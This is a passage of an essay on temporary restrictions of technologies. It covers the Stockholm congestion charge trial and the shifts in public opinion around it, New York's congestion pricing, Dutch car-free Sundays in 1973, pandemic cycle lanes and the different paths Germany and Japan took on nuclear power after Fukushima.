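Self-interest doesn't explain the change in support either. At any one time, people who paid often were much less favourable than people without cars, but support fell before the trial and rose afterwards in every group. Among those who paid often, it rose from 15 per cent to 53 per cent. Before the trial, support fell most steeply among people who did not expect to pay anything.

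Relief may have contributed, because the packed trains, jammed ring roads and technical failures that people feared before the trial mostly did not happen. Eliasson accepts this as part of the explanation but doubts it could produce such a large and lasting rise among all groups.

People may also resist any change, opposing a charge before it is introduced and then opposing its removal. This explanation fits the surveys fairly well but the referendum less well. The charge had been off for several weeks by then, so a simple preference for present arrangements should have made voters less inclined to bring it back.

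How the decision was made also mattered. Voters resented the mayor's broken promise, and the referendum gave the charge the democratic backing it had lacked. This could help explain why support kept rising after the vote, but not why it had already risen from 34 to 53 per cent before it.

Eliasson prefers an explanation from social psychology. Few people start with a settled view on road pricing, so they base one on their views about a subject they already care about, such as the environment or taxes. Before the trial, both sides argued in moral terms, and some arguments for the charge sounded like an attack on all drivers, which may have put off even motorists who would never pay it. Later, politicians presented the charge as a practical way to reduce queues and raise money, and the decision to spend the revenue on a motorway showed drivers that the charge was not an attack on them. The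 share of people with no opinion rose from about 10 to about 20 per cent after the referendum, as one would expect if people had stopped treating the charge as a moral issue.

This explanation accounts for more of the pattern than the others do, but Eliasson developed it after the event and concedes that none is conclusive on its own.

People also forgot that they had changed their minds. In a 2006 survey, 29 per cent of respondents said they had become more favourable that year. In a 2007 survey, only 13 per cent said they had become more favourable in 2006.

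If people adapt to a restriction and then forget they opposed it, their approval is weak evidence that it made them better off. They might have grown used to a worse arrangement in the same way, as they presumably once did to the traffic. The measured travel times are better evidence for the charge than the polls are.

Eliasson also asks whether advisers may tell politicians to impose an unpopular policy on the grounds that voters will like it later. A trial followed by a binding vote is a reasonable but incomplete answer. The public can still reject the policy, but Stockholm's residents had no vote on whether to hold the trial.

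### New York since January 2025

On 5 January 2025, New York began charging most drivers nine dollars to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, with no end date. Governor Kathy Hochul had postponed the charge in June 2024 and later revived it at a lower price (Trotter, 2026, *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*).

Opinion moved in the same direction as in Stockholm. In polls by Siena College, 29 per cent of voters in New York State supported the charge in December 2024 and 51 per cent opposed it. By 10 March 2025, 33 per cent supported it and 40 per cent opposed it. City voters, who had the most direct experience of the charge, supported it by 42 per cent to 35. Statewide, opposition fell by 11 points while support rose by only 4, so the main change was that fewer people objected. *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways*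 (2026), published by Streetsblog Massachusetts, which favours such charges, instead presents the shift as a conversion.

In November 2026, Hochul won re-election against Bruce Blakeman, who had promised to end the charge. Mike Lawler, a congressman who opposed it, lost his seat. Streetsblog New York City's *Election Recap* (2026) counts both results as victories for the policy. They are weak evidence, because the article also describes voters turning against Republicans over immigration raids and tariffs. But they do suggest that opposing the charge was no longer an easy way to win votes.

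The congestion charge seems to have improved traffic, but its effect on air quality is disappointing. In *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap* (2026), Kessler, who writes for a group that campaigned for the charge, cites research that found speeds in the zone rose by 11 per cent. Supporters have also claimed that the charge reduced air pollution. The city's Health Department compared the year before the charge with the year after and found that air quality "was not any different because of congestion pricing", as its commissioner says in Jewish Press' *Study Finds Air Quality Improvement After a Year of Congestion Pricing* (2026). Air quality did improve, as the headline says, but this continued a trend of almost 20 years.

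### What a short interruption misses

During a two-day transit strike, people can try a different line or walk from another station. They do not move house, change jobs or buy a bicycle, and no new railway is built. A short interruption therefore shows how hard it is to adjust quickly with what already exists, and usually makes a lasting restriction look more painful than it would be.

Stockholm's later figures support this. After allowing for changes such as fuel prices and employment, researchers found that traffic became more sensitive to the charge over time, with its elasticity (how strongly traffic responds to the price) going from −0.70 in 2006 to −0.85 in 2009. Drivers had more ways to adapt in three years than in seven months. Planners can narrow the gap by providing an alternative during a restriction, as many cities did with temporary cycle lanes during the pandemic.

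A short restriction can also make a technology seem easier to give up than it is. People can get through a few days by postponing journeys, using up stocks or asking a neighbour for help, but they can't keep this up for a year. The Dutch managed ten Sundays without private cars, but they still drove to work during the week.

Averages can also leave out the people a restriction hurts most. The Underground study covered only commuters who travelled by Tube on at least one day of the strike. Its estimate of gains and losses therefore omits people who had to walk or take a bus on both days, and people who lost two days' pay because they could not get to work.

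Surveys taken after a restriction have a similar gap. By 2011, most of the Stockholm drivers who often paid the charge supported it. But drivers who could no longer afford to cross the boundary would have dropped out of that group, leaving those who still found the trip worth the money. Several studies found that the charge did not fall more heavily on the poor overall, but this does not rule out serious hardship for a few households. Similarly, researchers found no effect on overall retail trade inside the boundary, though Eliasson allows that individual shops close to such a boundary may suffer.

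### The Amish telephone

The Old Order Amish, a Protestant community in North America, restricted telephones for far longer than any of these trials lasted. Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early 1900s. Around 1910 their church told them to take the phones out, partly because it feared that calls would encourage gossip and replace visits.

Doing without telephones altogether was hard, since a family might need a doctor or a vet in a hurry. From the 1930s, churches in the county began to let several households share a telephone in a small outdoor booth, often at the end of a lane. A farmer could still ring the vet, but he had to walk to the booth, and calls could not interrupt his family's dinner. This arrangement kept the uses people had missed and made others inconvenient.

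In this history's terms, the Amish kept the telephone but changed its default role. Over about 25 years, they tried home telephones, then a ban, and then a compromise. Few governments could copy the method directly, because church members had accepted a common discipline and risked exclusion if they broke it. The Amish also relied on a telephone network that other Americans built and paid for, so their restraint did not reduce the number of people they could call.

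## Restrictions made in emergencies

The Amish took a generation to decide what telephones were for, but governments facing fuel shortages, wars or epidemics have restricted technologies within days, usually without planning to redesign them. An emergency restriction still interrupts the same habits as a planned one, and it may give people who already wanted to change a technology's role an opportunity they didn't have before.

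### Kingdon's policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon examines why governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. He draws on 247 interviews with people who dealt with health and transport policy in Washington. In his account, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster or an alarming set of figures. Specialists, meanwhile, work on proposals whether or not anyone in power wants them. Political will depends on other factors, such as elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. If nobody has a workable proposal at that point, attention moves on and the window closes.

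Solutions therefore often exist before the problem they end up solving. Kingdon's example was federal money for public transport. Its supporters first promoted it as a cure for congestion, then for air pollution once the environmental movement had grown, and then as a way to save energy.

The idea is easy to misuse, because a historian can find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician behind any reform. A better test is to ask what people had ready before the emergency, and whether the same emergency led to reform where people had nothing ready.

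### Ten Sundays without cars

Arab oil producers embargoed the Netherlands in October 1973 mainly because its government supported Israel in that month's war, as Hellema, Wiebes and Witte explain in *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (2004). The Dutch had also secretly sent Israel ammunition and spare parts. The embargo looked like a serious threat to other countries too, because much of north-western Europe got its oil through Rotterdam.

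On 30 October 1973 the Dutch government activated the Distribution Act of 1939, an emergency law, and announced a ban on Sunday driving from 4 November. According to a chronology in SWOV's *De energiecrisis en de verkeersveiligheid in november en december 1973* (1974), a study by the Dutch road-safety institute, the ban ran from 3 a.m. to midnight, starting late enough for people to drive home from a Saturday night out. In December the government extended it to 3 a.m. on Monday. Foreigners could drive on the first Sunday but not on later ones. People who had to work could get an exemption if they had no public transport, but churchgoers generally could not.

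Offenders risked up to six years in prison or a fine of £17,500, but on the first Sunday the police fined them about £17, Norton-Taylor reported. By that evening they had fined only a dozen motorists in Amsterdam. The leader of a cabaret group was allowed to drive his equipment to a show in another town, but his performers had to follow by public transport.

Most people seem to have welcomed the ban. Families picnicked on the motorways and bicycle shops sold out, according to 99% Invisible, an American design podcast. Officials also used the ban to learn something about travel. The transport ministry commissioned Van den Broecke's *De autoloze zondagen 11 en 25 november 1973* (1973), a survey of how people had spent two of the Sundays. In both surveys that SWOV knew of, people had walked and cycled more than on a normal Sunday.

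The effect on fuel was modest. SWOV estimated traffic outside towns in November and December by counting vehicles on the main routes between regions, and compared it with the traffic it would have expected without the crisis:

| Days | Traffic compared with expectation |
|---|---|
| Sundays | −88% |
| Saturdays | +8% |
| Working days | −1% |
| Whole week | −11% |

People made some of their Sunday trips on Saturday instead. This was harder during the Suez crisis of 1956, when the government also banned Sunday driving, because most people still worked on Saturdays.

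In a survey of 118 garages, petrol sales were 1 per cent lower in November than a year earlier and 9 per cent lower in December. But in October they had been 13 per cent higher, probably because some drivers were stocking up. People near the border also bought petrol in whichever country was cheapest. SWOV therefore concluded that sales figures could not show how much people had driven. Any saving in oil was proportionally smaller than the saving in petrol, since oil also heated homes and supplied industry.

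Within two months it emerged that oil was still reaching Rotterdam. The last car-free Sunday was 6 January 1974. On 12 January, petrol rationing of 15 litres a week per private car replaced the Sunday driving ban and lasted about three weeks.

The ban had a small lasting effect on Dutch law, though not on transport policy. In 2001 the government published a standby rule for car-free Sundays in a future oil crisis, the *Regeling autoloze zondag bij oliecrisis* (Staatscourant, 2001). Its long list of exempt vehicles includes those of radio and television reporters.

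### Did the Sundays produce Dutch cycling policy?

Popular histories give the Sundays a larger role. A post on IET EngX (2023), a British engineering website, says they laid the groundwork for Dutch efforts to promote alternatives to the car. Open Magazine's *When the World Banned Cars on Sundays Back in 1973*, an Indian article from 2026, cites that post for the stronger claim that the crisis "directly reshaped Dutch urban planning". The post is a weak source, since at one point it describes the ban as a call for voluntary abstinence.

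The 1956 ban is evidence against the claim that a few Sundays without cars could turn a country towards cycling. Dutch car ownership rose from 45 per 1,000 people in 1960 to about 200 in 1970, according to Henk-Jan Dekker's *Between Protest and Counter-Expertise* (2022). The evidence is imperfect because there were fewer cars in 1956, so removing them made less difference.

The changes often attributed to the car-free Sundays had also begun before November 1973. By 1970, more than 500 cyclists and more than 400 children under 14 were dying on Dutch roads each year. In October 1971 a driver killed six-year-old Simone Langenhoff as she cycled to school near Eindhoven. Her father, a journalist, used his newspaper to call on parents to organise, and the resulting group, Stop de Kindermoord ("Stop the Child Murder"), blocked roads across the country.

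In 1972 a Dutch research group estimated that the roads needed for growing car use would cost billions of dollars, and 99% Invisible reports that hardly anyone in politics thought the country could build them all. Planners in Delft had already begun to redesign residential streets so that drivers had to move at walking pace among pedestrians and playing children. The Dutch call such a street a *woonerf*.

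In 1972 four architecture students in The Hague founded Dooievaar, a group that wanted ordinary cyclists to help plan the city's routes. About 1,500 people attended its demonstration in June 1973, including a former minister of public works. Engineers knew how to build cycle paths because the state had been adding them to main roads since the 1920s, when it taxed bicycles and cyclists expected something in return. Even at cycling's lowest point, around 1970, people in many Dutch cities made roughly 30 per cent of their trips by bicycle.

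By the autumn of 1973 the Dutch had already recognised the problem and had several solutions. They also had a new government, a coalition led by the Labour Party that had taken office in May. The oil crisis added a second reason to drive less, and the car-free Sundays let people see what their streets were like without cars. In 1974 activists held three protest rides for a car-free Amsterdam, and each drew a bigger crowd than the last. The Sundays may have contributed to this, but it is hard to tell how much, because children were still dying on the roads and that also gave people a reason to protest.

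Slower work followed the emergency restrictions. Local groups founded the Dutch Cyclists' Union in 1975, and by May 1976 at least eleven of its branches were compiling lists of dangerous or unpleasant places to cycle. In Amersfoort, volunteers handed out 3,000 questionnaires and got 300 back. They also persuaded the council to postpone its decision on a cycling plan until they had finished their own. An earlier, more general criticism of the town's traffic policy had received no response.

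In *Cycling Pathways*, Dekker (2022) dates the Dutch state's acceptance of responsibility for urban cycling to between 1975 and 1990. He adopts five explanations for cycling's success from other historians: the layout of towns, the available alternatives, the cultural status of cycling, government traffic policy and social movements. The list does not include a driving ban. The car-free Sundays probably helped a campaign that would have existed without them.

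### Similar bans in neighbouring countries

West Germany's government banned driving on four Sundays in November and December 1973 under an energy security law that parliament had passed on 9 November. Officials granted about a million exemptions, so GHDI, an archive of German historical documents, calls the ban largely symbolic. The government also limited speeds to 100 kilometres an hour on motorways and 80 on other main roads, planning to keep both limits for six months. It dropped the motorway limit in March 1974 after motorists' groups campaigned against it, and German motorways still have no general speed limit.

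Switzerland banned driving on three Sundays. A survey held by Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, compared visitor numbers at restaurants and resorts on the first of these Sundays with those of the week before, counting places reachable by public transport separately from the rest. Students in Burgdorf then proposed twelve car-free Sundays a year and collected enough signatures to force a national vote. In 1978, 64 per cent of voters rejected the proposal, and in 2003 a similar majority rejected a trial of four car-free Sundays a year.

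Denmark also banned Sunday driving, and cycling later did well there. But a more important similarity to the Netherlands was that many Danes still cycled and officials would listen to cyclists' groups. The Danish Cyclist Federation drew up a plan for Copenhagen's cycle network. Dekker, citing the historian Martin Emanuel, notes that the city never formally adopted it but that planners used it as a blueprint.

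Four countries with similar bans thus developed differently, and what the Danes and Dutch had in common already existed in 1973. These cases suggest that the ban was not enough by itself, though it may still have mattered in combination with a strong cycling movement.

### American cars after the war

The American restrictions of the Second World War lasted far longer. In February 1942 the government stopped factories from making cars for civilians so that they could make weapons. It rationed petrol in the eastern states from May and across the country from December, mainly to save tyres, because Japan had captured the plantations in South-East Asia that supplied most of the country's rubber. It also set a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour.

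Driving in the United States fell from 334 billion miles in 1941 to 208 billion in 1943, according to Federal Highway Administration figures for all motor vehicles. It rose to 341 billion miles in 1946, slightly above its pre-war level, and to 458 billion in 1950.

American buses and trams got worse as more people used them during the war, unlike the alternative to technology D in the invented example. They carried record numbers of passengers, but factories had little steel or rubber to spare for new ones, so people travelled in crowded and ageing vehicles. Meanwhile, many families had a car that was wearing out and savings that they could not spend on another.

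People did redesign American transport during the war, though, in favour of cars. A committee that President Franklin Roosevelt had appointed in 1941 planned a national motorway network. Its report, *Interregional Highways*, reached Congress in January 1944, and in December Congress approved a system of up to 40,000 miles, though it did not provide substantial funding until 1956. The restriction gave highway engineers an advantage because they were the people in Washington who had a plan.

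### Streets during the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, people avoided buses and trains for fear of infection, and traffic was light. Many European cities marked out temporary cycle lanes with paint and plastic posts, sometimes within days.

Sebastian Kraus and Nicolas Koch measured the effect in *Provisional COVID-19 infrastructure induces large, rapid increases in cycling* (2021). They combined daily readings from 736 bicycle counters in 106 European cities with records of where and when the cities had built cycle lanes, an average of 11.5 kilometres per city. They used difference-in-differences, the method of the Underground strike study, to compare cities with and without new lanes, allowing for factors such as weather. They found that the lanes increased cycling by 11 to 48 per cent on average, depending on how they set up the comparison.

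That range is wide, but even its lower end is a substantial effect for lanes made with paint and posts. The main doubt is whether cycling was about to grow faster anyway in the cities that built lanes. Comparing trends reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Counters also cannot distinguish new cyclists from existing ones who changed route to use a better lane. Kraus and Koch estimated health benefits of 1 to 7 billion dollars a year if people kept their new habits, which depended on whether cities kept the lanes.

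Paris made 52 kilometres of temporary cycle lanes permanent under its 2021 to 2026 cycling plan. The city had been building cycle lanes for years, and its mayor, Anne Hidalgo, won re-election in June 2020 promising more. In London, the borough of Kensington and Chelsea removed the temporary lanes on Kensington High Street in December 2020, after about seven weeks, when residents and shopkeepers complained.

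A legal challenge to the lanes in Berlin clarified what an emergency can justify. In September 2020 a court ruled in favor of an opposition politician who wanted eight of them removed. German traffic law required the city to show that a particular road was dangerous, and the court held that a pandemic was not a traffic danger. The city then produced traffic counts and accident figures for the streets concerned. A higher court suspended the ruling in October, and the lanes stayed.

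Closing a street to cars is cheaper than building a lane, but it can take more effort to maintain. New York closed about 83 miles of streets in 2020 and made its Open Streets programme permanent by law in 2021. That year the campaign group Transportation Alternatives checked the streets on the city's list and found that fewer than half, about 24 miles in total, were operating. Many relied on volunteers, who got tired of putting out barriers every morning.

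### Saving fuel in 2026

The war with Iran disrupted oil supplies in 2026, and several governments again restricted driving. South Korea barred each public-sector car from the roads one working day a week, based on the last digit of its number plate, and asked everyone else to do the same voluntarily (ABP Live, *Now You Can Drive Your Car Only 5 Days A Week*). Myanmar allowed private cars out on alternate days. Sri Lanka made Wednesday a holiday for schools and public offices and required motorists to register for a fuel pass (Republic World, *Sri Lanka Adopts This Unusual Strategy to Conserve Fuel*, 2026). Sri Lanka had introduced the same pass during its 2022 economic crisis, so there too the measure had survived mainly for use in later emergencies.

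Indian officials mostly relied on appeals. The chief minister of Bihar asked people to leave their vehicles at home one day a week, Raj reports in *Bihar CM Appeals To People For 'No Vehicle Day' Once A Week* (2026). The city of Indore wanted to make its annual No Car Day weekly. Its mayor said fuel consumption fell by 20 per cent on the previous year's No Car Day, according to ETV Bharat's *Madhya Pradesh* (2026), but a one-day fall may only mean that people filled their tanks the day before or after. In September, Pakistan halved fuel allocations for government vehicles for three months, Mishra reports in *Pakistan Orders 50% Fuel Cut For Govt Vehicles*.

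None of these measures, as reported, came with a permanent change to roads, public transport or the rules for drivers. South Korea came closest by exempting electric and hydrogen cars, which gave owners a small reason to switch. But switching would change what cars run on but not their role. Indore's plan might have led to lasting change, since the city already had a car-free day with an environmental purpose.

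Two-thirds of Dutch respondents supported bringing back car-free Sundays in a poll reported in Dutch News' *Will car-free Sundays come back?* (2026). They were much less keen on giving up the car individually or sharing lifts, according to NL Times. These answers are compatible, because giving up driving is harder when other people don't do it too.

### Why some measures last

Preparation seems to matter more than the length or severity of the restriction. Driving restrictions on at most ten Sundays helped a Dutch movement that already had proposals, whereas Americans drove more after almost four years without new cars than they had before. Paris could keep its temporary cycle lanes because it had a cycling programme, staff to run it and a mayor who had just won an election on it. Cities that began planning only after the streets had emptied had much less time, since traffic returned within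 months.

Emergency measures also need a reason that will still apply after the emergency ends. Berlin's lanes survived because the city could defend them as a road safety measure. The United States imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in January 1974 to save fuel. Road deaths fell sharply that year, and Congress made the limit permanent in January 1975, months after the embargo ended. Congress relaxed it for rural motorways in 1987 and repealed it in 1995. West Germany had a similar limit and a similar argument for it, but opposition from motorists ended the limit.

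The reason for Kensington's lanes also outlasted the pandemic, but the council still removed them, so a good reason does not guarantee that a restriction will last. As in Maas's survey, these are the cases that people remember. A proper test would follow every emergency restriction in a large sample of cities.

### Consent under emergency powers

A serious objection to using an emergency in this way is that people accept restrictions in a crisis that they would otherwise want to argue about, and officials can act before opponents have organised. The Dutch had five days' notice of a driving ban under a law from 1939. Someone who gives up driving on Sundays to get through a shortage has not agreed to give it up for cleaner air or quieter streets, and may reasonably feel tricked if the restriction stays. Swiss voters made this distinction when they put up with three car-free Sundays in 1973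 but refused twelve a year in 1978.

A partial reply is that the emergency only has to justify starting the restriction. Officials can set an end date and then seek approval through the usual procedures, as they did after the Stockholm trial. English law similarly lets councils introduce a traffic measure as an experiment for up to 18 months. Residents can object during that time, and the measure lapses unless the council makes it permanent. This is arguably more open than the way many cities gave their streets to cars, since few of them put that to a vote.

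Even if a vote is held later, opponents of the change can still object that they have to campaign to get the old arrangement back. It also matters who votes. San Francisco closed the Great Highway, a road along its Pacific beach, to cars in April 2020. In November 2024, 55 per cent of the city's voters chose to make it a park, but most voters in the neighbouring Sunset district, whose residents had used the road to get around, voted against it. In September 2025 the district's voters removed Joel Engardio, the city supervisor who had put the measure on the ballot.

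## Who redraws the rules: nuclear power in Germany and Japan after 2011

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan and caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station. About 160,000 people fled. Germany and Japan both took reactors out of use and changed their rules on nuclear power during the halt, but they gave the work to different kinds of people. Germany's government asked, in effect, how soon the country could manage without nuclear power, while Japan's new regulator asked what each reactor had to withstand before its owner could restart it. By the end of 2023 Germany had closed its last reactors, and Japanese companies had restarted 12 of theirs.

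### Germany's three-month moratorium

German governments had already decided the future of nuclear power twice before 2011, in opposite directions. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to end nuclear power, and parliament put the agreement into law in 2002. The law banned new plants and capped the electricity each existing reactor could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats raised those caps by enough for 12 more years of operation on average, and the extension had been in force for three months when the tsunami struck.

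On 14 March 2011 Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on the extension. The next day she and the leaders of the states with nuclear plants agreed to shut the seven oldest reactors. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service after a series of faults.

The legal basis was unclear from the start. The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2011), noted doubts about whether the government meant to suspend the extension or to have regulators stop particular plants. A chancellor cannot suspend an act of parliament, so the state environment ministries issued shutdown orders under the Atomic Energy Act.

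The timing also made people suspicious, because Baden-Württemberg, a state with four reactors, was due to vote on 27 March. Leaked minutes recorded the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, telling industrialists that the coming state elections were putting pressure on politicians. He said the minutes misreported him. The Christian Democrats still lost the state to a coalition led by the Greens.

### The engineers and the Ethics Commission

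The government ran two reviews during the moratorium. The Reactor Safety Commission, a standing body of engineers and scientists, examined the plants and had two months to consider floods, earthquakes, aircraft crashes and terrorist attacks. Parliament had passed a resolution on 17 March calling for a new risk analysis of every German plant in light of Fukushima. BREDL (2011), an American environmental group, quoted the resolution in testimony to advisers of the US nuclear regulator.

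Germany's Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) reported on 17 May and made no specific recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest plants for good, according to *RSK-Bericht zur Überprüfung der Kernkraftwerke vorgelegt*, a notice from the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt). The commission graded how much each plant could withstand beyond what its licence required, so *Raport komisji eksperckiej ds. bezpieczeństwa reaktorów* (2011), a summary by the Polish think tank OSW, was too blunt in reporting that none of the 17 reactors had passed. The commission judged German plants better protected than Fukushima Daiichi against floods and power cuts, though some of the oldest had little protection against a crashing aircraft. Mohrbach (2011), writing in a nuclear trade journal, went further than the commission and argued that a Fukushima-type accident was practically impossible in Germany.

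A government could have used these findings to justify strengthening the plants or closing only the weakest few. Merkel relied on the other review instead.

The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply had 17 members and worked from 4 April to 28 May. Its chairmen were Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, the president of the German Research Foundation. The other members included a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, the head of the chemical company BASF and a trade union leader, but no reactor specialist. One member, Reinhard Hüttl, later presented the results in Washington. *A Country Full of Energy*, the American-German Institute's report of his talk, describes the task as investigating whether Germany could speed up its exit from nuclear power, a remit that took the exit itself for granted.

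In Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply's *Germany's energy transition* (2011), the members set out two positions that they could not reconcile:

- **Categorical rejection.** Nobody can set limits to the damage from a nuclear disaster, in space or in time, so nobody should trade it off against benefits. People make roads and buildings safer by learning from accidents, but they cannot accept learning from accidents on this scale.
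- **Comparative assessment.** Every source of energy carries risks, so a country should compare the harms of all of them, including how likely each harm is. The answer may differ between countries and change over time.

The members agreed because they thought both positions led to the same policy in Germany. Someone who compared risks could also favour closing the reactors, since less risky sources could replace them. The members recommended ending nuclear power within a decade and keeping the eight idle reactors shut.

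The members cited the moratorium itself as part of their evidence, writing that the temporary shutdown had shown Germany could replace the 8.5 gigawatts from those eight reactors. But it had lasted only about ten weeks, in spring, and they conceded that other sources would have to cover the summer and winter peaks. The shutdown also did not show that the replacement power was less risky.

Merkel announced the new phase-out at the end of May, based on the ethics report, according to *Last decade of German nuclear power* by the industry news service World Nuclear News. Parliament approved it on 30 June by 513 votes to 79. The law ended the licences of the eight idle reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, up to the end of 2022. During the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, parliament let the last three run a little longer, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

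### How open the German review was

The review was very unlikely to end with Germany keeping the 2010 extension. The Social Democrats and Greens had written the original phase-out, and the coalition that reversed it no longer had the confidence to defend that decision. The Ethics Commission acknowledged that many Germans no longer asked "Nuclear power – yes or no?" but "Withdrawal sooner or later?" On the day the commission finished its work, more than 100,000 people marched in 20 cities to demand a faster exit, according to DW's *No delay* (2011).

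Germany also had an alternative to nuclear power ready when Fukushima created an opportunity to change policy. In January 2011, two months before the accident, the government's environmental advisers had published a plan for generating all of the country's electricity from renewable sources by 2050. SRU (2011), a summary of the plan, calls such a supply "possible, safe and affordable".

A government may reasonably decline to reopen a question that voters have argued over for decades. The 2011 law also stayed close to the 2002 timetable, under which the last reactors would probably have closed in the early 2020s, but it set fixed closing dates and shut eight reactors immediately. A fairer criticism is that the government presented a nearly settled decision as an inquiry. It could have asked the two commissions to compare keeping the extension, returning to the 2002 law and closing sooner,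 and to estimate what would replace the lost electricity in each case.

The Ethics Commission proposed an independent parliamentary representative who would check progress every year and help decide which plants could close, so that mistakes could be corrected later. The government set up annual monitoring with a panel of outside experts, but parliament never created the post. As a result, nobody had both the evidence and the authority to change the order of closures.

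### Biblis and the bill for compensation

On 18 March 2011 the environment ministry of Hesse ordered the power company RWE to stop both reactors at Biblis for three months. RWE complied and then sued, the only operator to do so. On 27 February 2013 the state's Higher Administrative Court ruled the orders unlawful for two reasons:

- The ministry had not given RWE a hearing before issuing them. Wieland (2014), in *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende*, describes this as a formal defect under Hesse's law on administrative procedure.
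- The ministry had also gone beyond its discretion, as POWER Magazine reports. The Atomic Energy Act let a regulator stop a plant to deal with a danger, and an accident in Japan did not establish one at Biblis.

Critics had raised the second point during the moratorium. The environmental research institute Öko-Institut (2011) argued that even a suspected danger calls for a full assessment, and that nobody had made one for any of the seven plants. The Federal Administrative Court rejected the state's appeal in December 2013.

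RWE's victory could lead to damages but could not restart Biblis, because the 2011 law had ended the plant's licences. Parliament's research service had advised in a second paper, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2011), that operators would have to challenge the orders in court to claim damages. In 2016 regional courts in Bonn and Hanover rejected claims by EnBW and E.ON, which had not challenged the orders.

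The large compensation bill came from the phase-out law, not the moratorium. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but found that parliament owed redress to companies that could no longer produce all the electricity the 2002 law had guaranteed them, and to those that had invested in their plants because of the 2010 extension. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about 2.43 billion euros. Sweden's Vattenfall received 1.425 billion and dropped an international arbitration claim, while RWE received 880 million, EnBW 80 million and E.ON 42.5 million.

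So the government paid partly for a promise that it had kept for only a few months. The failings at Biblis would have been easier to avoid. Hesse could have given RWE a hearing within days and assessed its reactors within weeks, and the courts might then have upheld the order.

### Japan's new regulator

Japan's reactors shut down gradually, without a general order. When the tsunami struck, 37 of the country's 54 reactors were running. Reactors in Japan have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident governors and ministers would not let them restart. The last one stopped in May 2012, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time in 42 years, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*, a chronology from the website Nippon.com. Two reactors at Ōi ran under provisional rules from July 2012 until September 2013, after which no reactors ran for almost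 two years.

Before the accident, Japan's safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in July 2012 that the industry had come to dominate its regulators. That September the government opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners do not answer to the economics ministry. In July 2013 the authority introduced new standards on natural disasters and terrorist attacks, and applied them to old reactors as well as new ones. Owners had to recalculate the largest earthquake and tsunami their plants might face and add protection against a meltdown. TEPCO installed filtered vents and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the largest nuclear plant in the world.

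The commissioners decide only whether a reactor meets the standards. When they approved the Sendai plant in 2014, their chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said he was not declaring it safe. It was up to the cabinet to decide whether Japan should use nuclear power at all.

In 2012 a Japanese government led by the Democratic Party offered the public three targets for nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030: zero, 15 per cent, or 20 to 25 per cent. It also brought 285 citizens together for a weekend of discussion, during which support for the zero option rose from about a third to nearly half. The consultation was in some ways more open than Germany's review because it offered real alternatives. Ministers then announced that they would aim to end nuclear power in the 2030s, but the cabinet did not adopt the plan in full. The Liberal Democratic Party won the election that December and abandoned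 the plan.

### Restarts since 2015

Sendai's two reactors restarted in 2015, the first to do so under the new standards. The Japanese figures below count each reactor's first restart, as listed in the Nippon.com chronology. Some of those reactors later stopped again for long periods.

| End of year | German reactors still in service | Japanese reactors restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 9 | 0 |
| 2015 | 8 | 2 |
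| 2018 | 7 | 9 |
| 2021 | 3 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 (September) | 0 | 15 |

For several years, Japan had fewer working reactors than Germany, even though Germany had decided to give them up. Strict conditions on using a technology can therefore stop it for longer than a decision to phase it out.

Governors and courts, as well as the regulator, held up restarts. The regulator approved two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2017, then barred TEPCO from running the plant from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures. The governor of Niigata, the surrounding prefecture, did not agree to a restart until November 2025. Reactor 6 started up in January 2026, nearly 14 years after it had stopped. In 2016 a court in Otsu halted two reactors at Takahama within weeks of their restart.

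In November 2024 the authority rejected the Tsuruga 2 reactor outright because an active fault might run beneath it. A scandal at the Hamaoka plant has since exposed a weakness in the authority's reviews, which rely on data from the companies. In January 2026 it emerged that the plant's owner, Chūbu Electric Power, had falsified data on earthquake resistance, and in July the authority announced that the company had tried to cover up evidence after the investigation began. Chūbu withdrew its application in September, and its president and chairman resigned.

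Japan has already undone part of the redesign. In 2012 it limited reactors to 40 years in principle, with a possible extension to 60. A May 2023 law lets them run longer and moves the decision on extensions to the economics ministry. One of the authority's five commissioners had voted against the change. In February 2025 the government dropped its 2014 promise to reduce Japan's dependence on nuclear power, partly because it expected AI data centres to need more electricity. In July 2026 it announced plans to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s.

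Yet only 15 of the 54 reactors had restarted by then, and they have no permanent place to send their waste. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that the cooling pool at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's reactor 6 is 88 per cent full and that three plants will run out of space within five years. Inspectors who approve reactors one at a time cannot solve this system-wide problem. Germany's Ethics Commission had a broader task and discussed disposal, recommending that later generations should be able to retrieve the waste.

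### What replaced nuclear power in Germany

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) made the best-known estimate of the cost in Germany in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate what each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running, and compared this with actual output. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists put the social cost at about 12 billion dollars a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* puts the extra deaths at 1,100 a year.

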